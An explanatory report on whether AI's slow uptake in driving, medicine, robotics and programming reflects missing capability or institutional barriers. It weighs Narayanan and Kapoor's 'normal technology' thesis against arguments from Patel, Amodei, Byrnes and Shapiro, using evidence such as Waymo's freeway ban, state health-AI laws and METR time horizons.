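# Capability stalls and deployment stalls in driving, medicine and robotics

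## The two kinds of stall, and the steps from a working system to its use

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been slow to enter everyday use in driving, medicine and robotics. Google began work on a self-driving car in 2009, and Waymo, which grew out of that project, first offered driverless rides on freeways in 2025, according to Ethan Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. People give two main explanations for such long delays. One is that the machines cannot yet do the work well enough. The other is that they can, or nearly can, but regulation, liability, certification, payment, cost and established ways of working keep them out of use.

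Driverless trucks have faced a deployment stall, and driverless taxis a capability stall. United States rules require the driver of a truck that stops on a highway to set out warning triangles around it within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody aboard can't do, however well it drives. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, removed this obstacle by allowing flashing lights on the cab instead, first under a temporary waiver in October 2025 and a year later under a five-year exemption. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* describes the exemption. A month after it was granted, three Waymo taxis drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred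 the company from the state's freeways until it could show that it had corrected the fault. A government agency decided whether the vehicles could run in both cases, but only the taxis were stopped because of how they drove.

A capability stall is slow progress that occurs because no available system can do the whole task reliably enough, regardless of rules and prices. A deployment stall is low use of a system that can do the task, caused by rules, liability, certification, workflow, payment or cost. A barrier is anything other than the system's own performance that keeps it from being used. A rough test is to imagine that there were no rules and the machine were free. If people would still have to do the task themselves, it is a capability stall.

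"Reliably enough" is usually judged against the human standard, which is the measured performance of the people who now do the task, on a stated test. The choice of test matters because crashes per million miles and conduct at roadworks are both fair tests of a driver, and a machine can pass one and fail the other. The reliability required also depends on whether the use is autonomous, where the machine's output takes effect without a human check, or assistive, where a human decides. Software that drafts a radiologist's report is assistive, but would be autonomous if its report went straight to the patient. A system may be good enough for assistive use years before anyone should trust it to work alone.

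The truck and the taxi are both Level 4 vehicles on the scale set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within stated places and conditions, with no human ready to take over. Because the definition allows for such limits, a taxi that serves city streets but stays off freeways, as Waymo's did in California after the ban, is still a Level 4 vehicle, though it does a smaller task.

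### Four stages between a method and its effects

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the path from a new technique to its effects on society into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products that people and firms can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises. If a technology is disruptive enough, diffusion may require changes in how firms organise themselves, in social norms and in law.

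Each stage has its own measure. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay *AI as Normal Technology* pair invention with benchmark scores, innovation with uplift studies (trials of whether professionals work better with the product), adoption with surveys, and diffusion with economic indicators. Success on one measure is weak evidence of success on the next. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam candidates. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very weak evidence of whether it could practise law, since lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.

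A failure of invention is a capability stall, and failures of adoption and diffusion are mostly deployment stalls, but innovation contains some of each, as in the case of self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor compare these cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved in a loop, as better performance produced better data, which improved performance further. This took AlphaZero a few hours but took the cars more than two decades, because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round of driving on real roads. In those years the cars could not do the whole task, so by the definition above the stall was one of capability. But its length depended partly on how much risk people would accept while the cars learned.

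Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the large economic effects of AI will take decades even if its capabilities advance quickly. One can use their stages without accepting this argument.

### Eight conditions for wide use

Four stages are too coarse to show where a particular system has stalled. The following list gives the conditions a system must meet before it is widely used, with an example of a failure to meet each one.

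1. It does the typical case. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that in practice arrives only once somebody suspects the disease. This is a capability stall.

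2. It does the rare case. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several had passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Rare situations stop being rare for a large operator: one that comes up in one trip out of ten thousand will come up about once a day in a fleet that makes ten thousand trips a day. Most people would call a failure here a capability stall, but the label is open to dispute.

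3. Someone can show that it does both. FMCSA refused the first request to replace triangles with cab lights in December 2024. The applicants had offered a test-track study with 48 participants and observations of some 7,000 vehicles passing a parked truck on one stretch of a Texas interstate. In *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) the agency judged this too little to support an exemption for every driverless truck in the country. It did not find that the lights were worse than triangles. Whether missing proof counts as a capability stall or a deployment stall is also in dispute.

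4. The people with a veto permit it. The triangle rule itself is the plain example, since it demanded a pair of hands and no quality of driving could supply them. The veto need not belong to the state. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, put a person back in the driver's seat in May 2025, only weeks after its first driverless runs, and cited a request from the truck maker Paccar, as Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* reports. A system that works and lacks permission is in a deployment stall.

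5. Someone answers for its errors. A doctor who let a chatbot decide on a treatment would still face the malpractice suit if the treatment went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), list malpractice liability among the things that stop doctors from delegating their decisions in this way. If the chatbot is in fact as good as the doctor, the result is a deployment stall.

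6. Someone pays for it. Suppose that an insurer pays a clinic a fee when a doctor reads an eye scan and nothing when a machine does. The clinic then loses money on every scan it gives to the machine, however accurate the reading. This too is a deployment stall.

7. It fits the work around it. Factories gained little from electric power at first. The economic historian Paul David, whose account Narayanan and Kapoor use, found that nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station the gains had still not reached the productivity statistics. They came once owners had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained. The motors worked all along, so the stall was one of deployment.

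8. It costs less than the human. Kodiak, another trucking developer, delivered more than 1,300 autonomous loads for the furniture retailer IKEA over four years with a safety observer on board, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*. A haulier that pays for the observer as well as the computer saves little on wages. High cost is normally a deployment stall, but if the observer is there because the truck still needs one, the expense is a symptom of missing capability.

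Most of these labels are easy to agree on. The rare case and the proof are harder, and much of the disagreement over AI's slow progress in the physical world is about how to label them.

No driver handles everything, so "does the rare case" needs a cut-off, and whoever sets it partly decides which stall there is. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports both the ban, which was imposed over construction zones, and an analysis of federal data that shows Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling. If the fleet as a whole crashes less often than human drivers do, the ban looks like a barrier when judged by total crashes, but like a correct response to a missing skill when judged by what the cars do near a road crew. Both tests are reasonable, and choosing between them is partly a choice about which harms count most.

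A system without proof of safety may be dangerous, but it may also be safe and lack a long enough record, or its maker may have run the wrong tests. Someone who blames institutions can argue that the demand for evidence is itself the barrier, particularly if nobody asks for comparable evidence from the people who do the work now. The obvious reply is that a hospital or road authority cannot act on reliability it has no way to observe, and that producing the record is part of the maker's job.

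Whether a stall is one of capability or deployment also depends on how broadly the task is defined. Karen Levy, whose study of truckers Narayanan and Kapoor quote, notes that besides driving, truckers inspect the truck twice a day, keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, make repairs, deal with paperwork and sometimes load and unload. A truck that can drive itself on an interstate still leaves much of the trucker's job undone. If hauliers keep their drivers to do the rest, highway driving is in a deployment stall while the trucker's job as a whole is in a capability stall.

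### Why a chart of adoption cannot settle the matter

Wide use normally needs all eight conditions, so a flat adoption curve implies that at least one has failed, but not which. Any of the 255 possible combinations of failures (2⁸ − 1) could produce the same curve. Waymo's driverless trips on Californian freeways fell to zero in November 2026, and the data would show the same zero if the state had banned the cars to protect taxi drivers' jobs. A rising curve is not reliable evidence of capability either, since hospitals were using the sepsis tool while it missed most of the cases it was meant to detect.

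The meaning of a chart also depends on which uses it counts. In August 2024 a survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast that figure with the share of working hours it accounted for, which was only 0.5% to 3.5% because most of those adults used it seldom. Surveys of doctors have the same weakness. The American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors use AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this includes the transcription of dictated notes. About 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. In all of these uses AI assists the doctor, so a chart of them provides almost no evidence about whether a machine could diagnose alone.

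Narayanan and Kapoor object to such figures because "deployment is not diffusion". By deployment they mean putting a capability into a product that people can reach. This report defines a deployment stall by use, so a product that is open to everybody can still be in one. Their example is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after the release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. The models may have been no better for what those people wanted, or hardly anyone may have known which model to pick from the menu. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, which suggests that the menu was the obstacle, but this is imperfect evidence because GPT-5 was also a new model.

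It is just as hard to tell from employment charts which kind of stall has occurred. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. Narayanan compares this with projections that the profession will grow for decades, and he doubts that the reason for this growth is any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He may be right, but the growth in jobs would look the same if the software read ordinary scans well and failed on unusual ones.

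The two readings lead to very different expectations about takeoff, the passage from AI that does a modest share of human work to AI that does all of it and more. People disagree about how fast takeoff would happen. In a deployment stall, systems become more capable but nobody uses them. This unused ability is called a capability overhang, and use can jump once the barrier is removed. In a capability stall there is no unused ability, so repealing every rule would change little until the machines improved.

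## The case that institutions are the main brake

One explanation for slow progress is that the machines are ready, or soon will be, and institutions are holding them back. These institutions include legislatures, regulators, professional bodies and insurers, as well as the settled ways hospitals and firms work. An article from CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, states this view with little qualification. It predicts that AI will diagnose better than people do, and argues that existing law already covers high-risk uses. It concludes that the extra requirements in the European Union's AI Act would "discourage and delay the application of AI in areas where it could improve safety", and that people would die or be injured as a result. This argument depends on a forecast about the machines as well as the rules, because it holds only if the delayed system would have been safer than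 the doctor or driver it was meant to replace.

Narayanan and Kapoor have developed the argument much further. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement", so they expect economic change to take decades.

### Speed limits at every stage

Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* list speed limits for each of the four stages between a method and its effects. Invention slows when researchers herd onto the same approach. Innovation is slow because turning a model into a product takes "last mile" work, and because a model that can do something once may not do it reliably. Adoption takes time because people must learn how to use the product and satisfy themselves that it is safe. Diffusion takes time because firms must reorganise and laws and norms must change.

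These limits compound in safety-critical work. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, follows their reasoning closely. Complex models are hard to understand, so developers cannot foresee during testing every condition a system will meet in use. Cautious buyers therefore wait for a track record, which grows slowly because only a few early adopters are producing one. Developers need the same experience to improve the next version. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in such fields "AI diffusion lags decades behind innovation".

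Some of the knowledge a system needs is also hard to obtain. Firms keep valuable knowledge as trade secrets, and much of what employees know about how their organisation works is unwritten. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies will not let developers run as many of these as they like. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies are right to limit them.

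They argue that even a very clever system could not get round many of these constraints, because the limits are "external to those systems" and would remain if an AI improved its own design. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the cost of failing to modernise it is enormous. Earlier software has also taken many of the easy gains, so AI often speeds up work that was not causing the delay. If a permit takes 100 days and drafting takes five of them, software that drafts instantly shortens the wait by 5%. In law and some other competitive fields, the gain may disappear altogether because both sides use the time saved to produce more work for each other.

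The estimate of decades rests partly on history and partly on the difference between individual and institutional change. Individual users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, while reforming an institution requires collective action, and nobody can say how long that will take. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

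Narayanan and Kapoor also want to keep many of these limits. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" and think people should remain in charge of consequential decisions. CEPA's article treats the same brake as a danger to the public.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold the institutional view in its pure form either, since they put a lot of weight on unreliability. The two examples in Prospect's summary of their thesis, sepsis prediction and self-driving cars, are both capability stalls. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to keep humans in control largely because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using, which is a limit of the technology.

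Their distinctive claim is that wide use would still take decades even if the machines became reliable. The sepsis tool did not work, so the evidence for this claim has to come from a technology that did.

### How long factories took to use electricity

Factory electrification is the main historical example. Paul David presented it to the American Economic Association in 1990 to persuade economists that they could learn about computers from the history of the electric dynamo. Edison and Swan introduced the carbon filament lamp in 1879, and central generating stations opened in New York and London in 1881. Yet at the end of the century electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, and David (1990) estimates that they took roughly another two decades to reach half. He observed that 1900 was as long after the first lamps as 1990 was after the first memory chips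 and microprocessors.

The delay had a physical cause. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove a whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners therefore built the factory on several floors around the engine, according to History News Network's account of David's paper. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, belts and building gained little. Some owners went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft.

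The large gains came from unit drive, which puts a separate motor on every machine. A factory with unit drive needed no long shafts, so it didn't need a tall reinforced building to hold them close to the engine. It could occupy a single floor, with the machines arranged in the order of the work. The motors also used less energy, but Devine showed in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) that getting more output from the same capital and labour mattered more. He puts the whole change from steam and water power to individual motors between 1880 and 1930.

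Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose markedly only after the First World War, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Historians partly credit new management methods and the economic conditions of the 1920s, so electric motors and old factory buildings cannot fully explain the rise and its delay.

The example shows that a working technology can take decades to deliver its main benefits, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of regulation. The obstacles were machinery that owners had already paid for, buildings of the wrong shape and a way of organising work, and changing the law would not have removed them. If AI in hospitals is in the same position, lighter rules will help less than CEPA's article implies, because the hospital would still have to reorganise.

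It is uncertain whether AI is in the same position. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that defenders of short timelines would answer that AI is unusually flexible and might adapt to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to change the job. A program that can read the same forms and use the same software as a clerk does not need a new building. New firms can also start without the old arrangements and take customers from firms that keep them. Both points seem strongest in office work, and they are weaker in medicine, where a new firm needs the same licences as an old one.

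One episode is also a weak basis for a forecast. The economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good parallel but wants to give equal weight to two others. The great productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies, and the boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early. A long delay therefore does not guarantee a large payoff. Productivity figures are also a poor gauge of when a technology has arrived, since productivity can surge without a new technology.

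### Laws that reserve the decision to a clinician

A statute can create a much cleaner deployment stall than an old factory building can. If the law says that a licensed person must decide, a machine may not decide, however accurate it is. By the end of 2025, 21 American states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026). Some of them only require clinics to tell patients when they are dealing with AI. Others reserve decisions to people:

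- Illinois (HB 1806) forbids AI to make independent therapeutic decisions in behavioural health. It also forbids AI to generate treatment plans there unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them.
- California (SB 1120, in force since January 2025) forbids health plans to decide whether care is medically necessary solely on the basis of AI or another automated algorithm. A human clinician must review the case.
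- Maryland has imposed similar requirements since October 2025.
- Texas forbids insurers to leave utilisation review, the check on whether a treatment is warranted, to AI without a human reviewer. Arizona, Connecticut and Nebraska have passed or are bringing in comparable laws.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from using titles, phrases or designs that suggest a health professional's licence. The law restricts how a company may present a system but not what the system may do.

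Mondaq's briefing mentions no level of accuracy at which the duty of human review would end. That duty turns autonomous use into assistive use. A program might write a thousand treatment plans an hour, but a clinic in Illinois could use only as many as its licensed staff had time to approve. Better software would raise that number only if it made the plans quicker to check.

These laws show that an institution can hold back a capable machine indefinitely, but they are weaker evidence that institutions have been the main brake so far. Twenty-nine states had passed no law on AI in health care by the end of 2025, and the strictest provisions cover only behavioural health and insurers' decisions, which leaves out most of medicine. The laws are also too recent to explain why AI made so few diagnoses on its own before 2025, though older rules on licensing and malpractice may explain some of that.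 Illinois has created a deployment stall only if some system can do a therapist's work. If none can, repealing the law would expose patients to bad treatment and do little to speed up useful deployment.

The direction of the law is not settled either. State legislatures had 177 bills on AI in health care pending in 2026. But a White House executive order in December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they considered too burdensome, and Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill in March 2026 that would put that order into statute.

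### The objection from chatbots and coding tools

Anyone who argues that institutions greatly slow AI down has to explain why ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults less than two years after its first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Programmers have gone further than most in adopting AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reports that some companies now write very little code by hand and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code.

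Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a widely shared chart of ChatGPT's first two months makes unfair comparisons. Facebook and Instagram were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix required a subscription and launched with few titles. The chart also stops too early. ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, so its average growth fell from 50 million new users a month to about 8 million. The first users were curious people trying something new, and two months is too short for anyone to rearrange their work.

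Their broader reply is that many people using AI lightly is different from letting it make consequential decisions. The survey behind the 40% figure implied that generative AI had raised labour productivity by only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Price also weakens the comparison with personal computers, because a computer was a large purchase, whereas anyone could try a chatbot for free.

AI adoption feels fast, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because a new feature reaches everyone on the day of its release. Each person must then decide at once whether to use it, even if most decide against it. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while prices fell and connections improved. Narayanan and Kapoor had at first attributed the feeling to a cognitive bias, but later decided they were mistaken.

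The reply is a good answer to the chart of users, because even a hundred million people asking a chatbot for recipes wouldn't show whether a hospital will let it prescribe. But the productivity estimate dates from August 2024, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a survey of adults leaves out the use of AI inside companies' own systems and probably misses the heaviest users. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a count of users, since people seldom keep paying for a novelty, and the recurring revenue of AI companies has grown at some of the fastest rates on record.

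Coding is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI use rose quickly there even though the work is skilled and well paid and mistakes can be expensive. Their original essay called AI's effect on real software engineering apparently modest, which now looks like an underestimate. Still, coding fits the idea of external limits quite well, because it had few barriers to adoption. Nobody needs a licence to write software, a programmer can usually test the result within minutes, and a company can often reverse a mistake before it does much harm.

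But missing capability can explain the same facts equally well. On this account, programmers started using models when the models became good at programming, and doctors don't let models make decisions because the models are not yet good enough at medicine. Light and consequential use do differ, but that difference doesn't explain why people stop at light use. A doctor may refuse to delegate a diagnosis because it could lead to a malpractice suit, or because the chatbot is wrong too often.

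### Critics of the word "normal"

*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion", and that they are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that they infer too much from this. Slow adoption, it argues, is evidence about institutions and provides little evidence about the technology itself, so a transformation could take decades and still be unlike any before it.

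According to the critique, social media, search engines and smartphones are also better comparisons than the personal computer, because they took off within years. Electricity may not belong in the same class as AI either, since earlier technologies helped people act on their own thinking, while AI can do some of the thinking for them. If that is right, the forty-year delay in the factories is a poor guide, because part of it was the time managers needed to work out what to do with motors. An AI system might help work out its own use, but it could not grant itself a licence or vote to amend a statute.

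*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related complaint. Its author understands Narayanan to expect that AI systems will gradually become able to substitute for humans in much of their work over the next few decades, and thinks this is too great a change to call normal. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to brain work, and it is unclear what they would turn to next. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that normal does not mean mundane. They say they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but added "Normal" to contrast their view with the belief that superintelligence is approaching.

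Much of this disagreement is about how large the change will be, and the critics could be right about that without showing that institutions are a weak brake. Someone who thinks AI is already extraordinary and institutions are slow should expect a large capability overhang, meaning a wide gap between what AI can do and what it is used for.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of the thesis but rejects the half about risk. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss his essay in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Thompson notes that American growth has been average, that unemployment is below 5%, and that employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. These figures are consistent with either a capability stall or a deployment stall. On risk, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow diffusion offers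 little protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI.

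## The case that missing capability is the main brake

People may make only light use of AI because it can't be trusted with more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes this view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that AI has spread slowly through firms, outside programming, because the models lack abilities that firms would pay for. Others say that every technology takes a long time to diffuse, which Patel calls "cope", an excuse that hides the missing abilities. He still expects AI that can do nearly all office work within a decade or two.

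### What a firm gets from a new employee

Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said she had lately been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses what makes human workers valuable. A person picks up each small task from a few corrections. With AI, the biologist's lab would need one custom training run for macrophages on slides prepared in its own way, another for the next task, and so on, and the runs would cost more than they saved. Jobs are full of such tasks, which vary from day to day, so he thinks developers cannot automate even one job by training a model on a fixed list of skills. The missing ability is continual learning, learning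 from experience on the job.

Patel finds indirect evidence in AI companies' spending on practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models could soon learn such things on the job, that money would be wasted. One reply is that teaching Excel once is cheaper than teaching it again at every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools but says that most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge. He makes a similar point about robots. People need very little training to do useful work with today's robot hardware by remote control, so he thinks the main thing missing is a machine that learns as people do.

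Patel argues that if a model could learn like an employee, firms should take it on even faster than they hire people. It could read a firm's messages and files in minutes and absorb what other copies of itself had learned. Firms hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and a bad hire is expensive. With a model, a firm could vet one copy and then start as many more as it liked. Firms haven't taken on models this way, and Patel concludes that the models are nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers. Those workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the revenue of AI companies four orders of magnitude lower.

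Low revenue alone doesn't show that missing capability is the main brake, because a capable model that nobody was allowed to use would also earn little. The argument depends on whether adopting an AI is like hiring a person.

### The comparison with skilled immigrants

Patel's main support comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes argues that economics teaches habits of thought that work badly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The first bad habit comes from the words "labour" and "capital". Anyone who classes AI as capital, like electric motors, will probably expect it to spread as slowly as they did. In the passage that Patel quotes, Byrnes asks how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and says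 that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. Presumably they work out for themselves what an employer needs, so the employer doesn't have to reorganise the office first.

Byrnes says that a future AI with general human ability will integrate quickly. Patel reasons backwards from this that because AI has not integrated quickly, it lacks general ability. The inference is sound if Byrnes is right, but it shows only that no model can yet replace a whole worker. We can infer very little from it about a program that does one thing, such as reading one type of scan. That program can't look for a vacancy or ask a colleague how the hospital files its reports, so it might sit unused even if it read scans perfectly.

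The comparison also fails for some very capable humans. A software engineer who moves to the United States with a work visa can start writing code in the first week, because programmers need no licence. A surgeon with twenty years' experience abroad generally has to pass American licensing exams and, in most states, repeat some years of supervised training before practising alone. Even an excellent surgeon can therefore spend years in a deployment stall. Even the engineer needed a visa first, which is the slowest step for many immigrants, and "immediately" leaves it out. Immigrants also have the legal standing, which an AI lacks, to hold a licence, sign a contract and answer in court for a mistake.

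Patel's argument is therefore strongest in programming and ordinary office work, where a firm can hire almost anyone. It also applies to some extent to robots in warehouses and homes, where workers need no professional licence. In driving, whether it applies depends on what local authorities allow, because the test an immigrant can usually pass within weeks doesn't license a driverless car. The argument is weak in medicine, because in many cases the law would keep even a capable machine from practising alone.

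In his 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Patel says he has tried for years to build tools for simple text tasks in his own business, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he cannot coach them to improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people. No regulator or compliance department is stopping him, so this looks like a capability stall, though it is only one employer's experience.

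### Why success half the time is not usable ability

A measure of ability that doesn't depend on use helps show whether low use reflects low ability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating human completion time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both horizons measure task difficulty in terms of human completion time, not how long the model works.

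Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above that length. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the task length by a factor of five or more. Many employers would want far better than 80%. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. A logistic curve through the two Mythos figures, with task length on a logarithmic scale, would put it at about four minutes or less. This extrapolation is rough and could be badly wrong, but it suggests that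 a model that can do a two-day task half the time is still far from doing such work reliably enough that nobody needs to check it.

Small errors also add up over a long job. Suppose that a job has 20 steps, that a mistake at any step ruins it, and that nobody catches mistakes. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it finishes the job with probability p²⁰:

| Success on each step | Success on the 20-step job |
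|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed at a 100-step job only 37% of the time. This estimate is too low where a model can notice and fix its own mistakes, as coding agents often do by running tests. It also treats failures as random, but they are only partly so. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts help only on the tasks with mixed results.

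A model that fails half the time can still be useful as an assistant if its work is quick to check. Suppose a model gets a 16-hour task right half the time, and a person must redo every failure from scratch. If checking takes two hours, the person spends ten hours on average instead of 16. If it takes eight hours, the model saves no time. Code is quick to test, whereas a doctor who wants to check a diagnosis may have to examine the patient again. This difference in checking time could explain much of the gap in uptake between programming and medicine, even without regulation.

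METR's tasks probably overstate how well models would do at a job. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the human completion times come from people with little background in them. Someone who knew the project well might finish much sooner, so a model that matches a newcomer's eight hours can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Models' other skills also lag behind their software skills. In a note, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

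### Amodei: fast, but not instant

Replying to Patel in February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thinks diffusion is real and that limits on the models don't fully explain it. But he rejects the idea that AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies, and expects its diffusion to be "extremely fast, but not instant".

His best evidence is Claude Code. He told Patel that individual developers and start-ups adopt a new product like this many months before a large food company does. Both can buy the same model, so its abilities are unlikely to explain the gap. At the large company, lawyers and security and compliance staff must approve the tool, leaders must decide that it is worth perhaps $50 million, and managers must then work out how to give it to 3,000 developers. These are barriers in the strict sense, but they delay adoption by months, and Narayanan and Kapoor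 expect decades. Anthropic's revenue meanwhile grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

Amodei sells the product, so he has a reason to describe its adoption as fast, but he also plans his spending around a delay between capability and revenue. He had a hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one or two years away, and thought that trillions in revenue might follow a year or two later, or five at most. Anthropic must order computing power a year or two ahead. He said that if it bought $1 trillion worth for the end of 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's spending plans were cautious compared with those of the largest data-centre builders. Patel suspected that such caution fits better with slower progress in the models themselves.

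The two men disagree less than the word "cope" implies. Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei said that AI was not basically at AGI. Amodei also said that deployment was being blocked by AI's inability to use a computer screen reliably. Scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months, but he wanted them higher.

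Amodei and Patel disagree more about learning on the job. Amodei thinks a model can often do without it, because it can read in one sitting what a new employee takes months to absorb. Programmers seldom complain that Claude is unfamiliar with their code. Patel replied that code is unusual, since most of what an engineer needs to know is written down in it. That seems right, since a video editor learns a presenter's taste over months of conversation, much of which is never written down. Amodei guessed that in one to three years Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked for him for six months, and gave this about even odds.

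### Shapiro: firms are not waiting for a drop-in worker

In *Dwarkesh Patel is WRONG about the "Output Gap"*, David Shapiro, who publishes as daveshap, objects to comparing AI with an employee at all. He argues that disruptive technologies rarely replace workers one for one. People who wanted faster transport got the car rather than a mechanical horse, and the car required new roads. Similarly, he says, firms will break jobs into tasks and give some tasks to AI, but first they have to settle which data an agent may see, who is liable for what it does and how to satisfy auditors. He cites virtualisation, which lets one physical computer act as several, as a precedent. It worked in the early 2000s but took nearly a decade to become standard in large companies.

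Shapiro is right that a system can be valuable without replacing anybody, which Patel's hiring argument barely allows for. Shapiro's list of obstacles is less convincing. One is that security staff worry an agent with the wrong permissions might read every email in the company. But firms already give some employees that kind of access, because they have reason to trust those employees and can dismiss or sue them. If security staff distrust an agent because nobody can predict its behaviour, the obstacle is partly a lack of reliability, which better models could fix. Shapiro declares that "the technology has done its part" but offers no evidence that agents would do the work well once they had the permissions.

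A commenter on Patel's post objected that Claude Code took serious engineering to build, and that the same model is much less useful to a programmer through an ordinary chat window. If nobody had built such tools, Patel might have concluded that the models were useless for coding. Models may now seem useless in other professions for the same reason. That would still be a capability stall, but product engineers could end it without a better model.

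### What would prove Patel wrong

The clearest refutation of Patel's view would be a model that firms could train like an employee, and that worked as reliably as one, but that they still didn't use in fields with no licensing rules. Nobody has built such a model, so that test is not yet possible in 2026. Patel's view is also hard to refute because he expects to say that the models of 2030 still need "X, Y, and Z" before they can earn trillions. If any shortfall in revenue counts as proof that some unnamed ability is missing, no revenue below trillions could count against his view.

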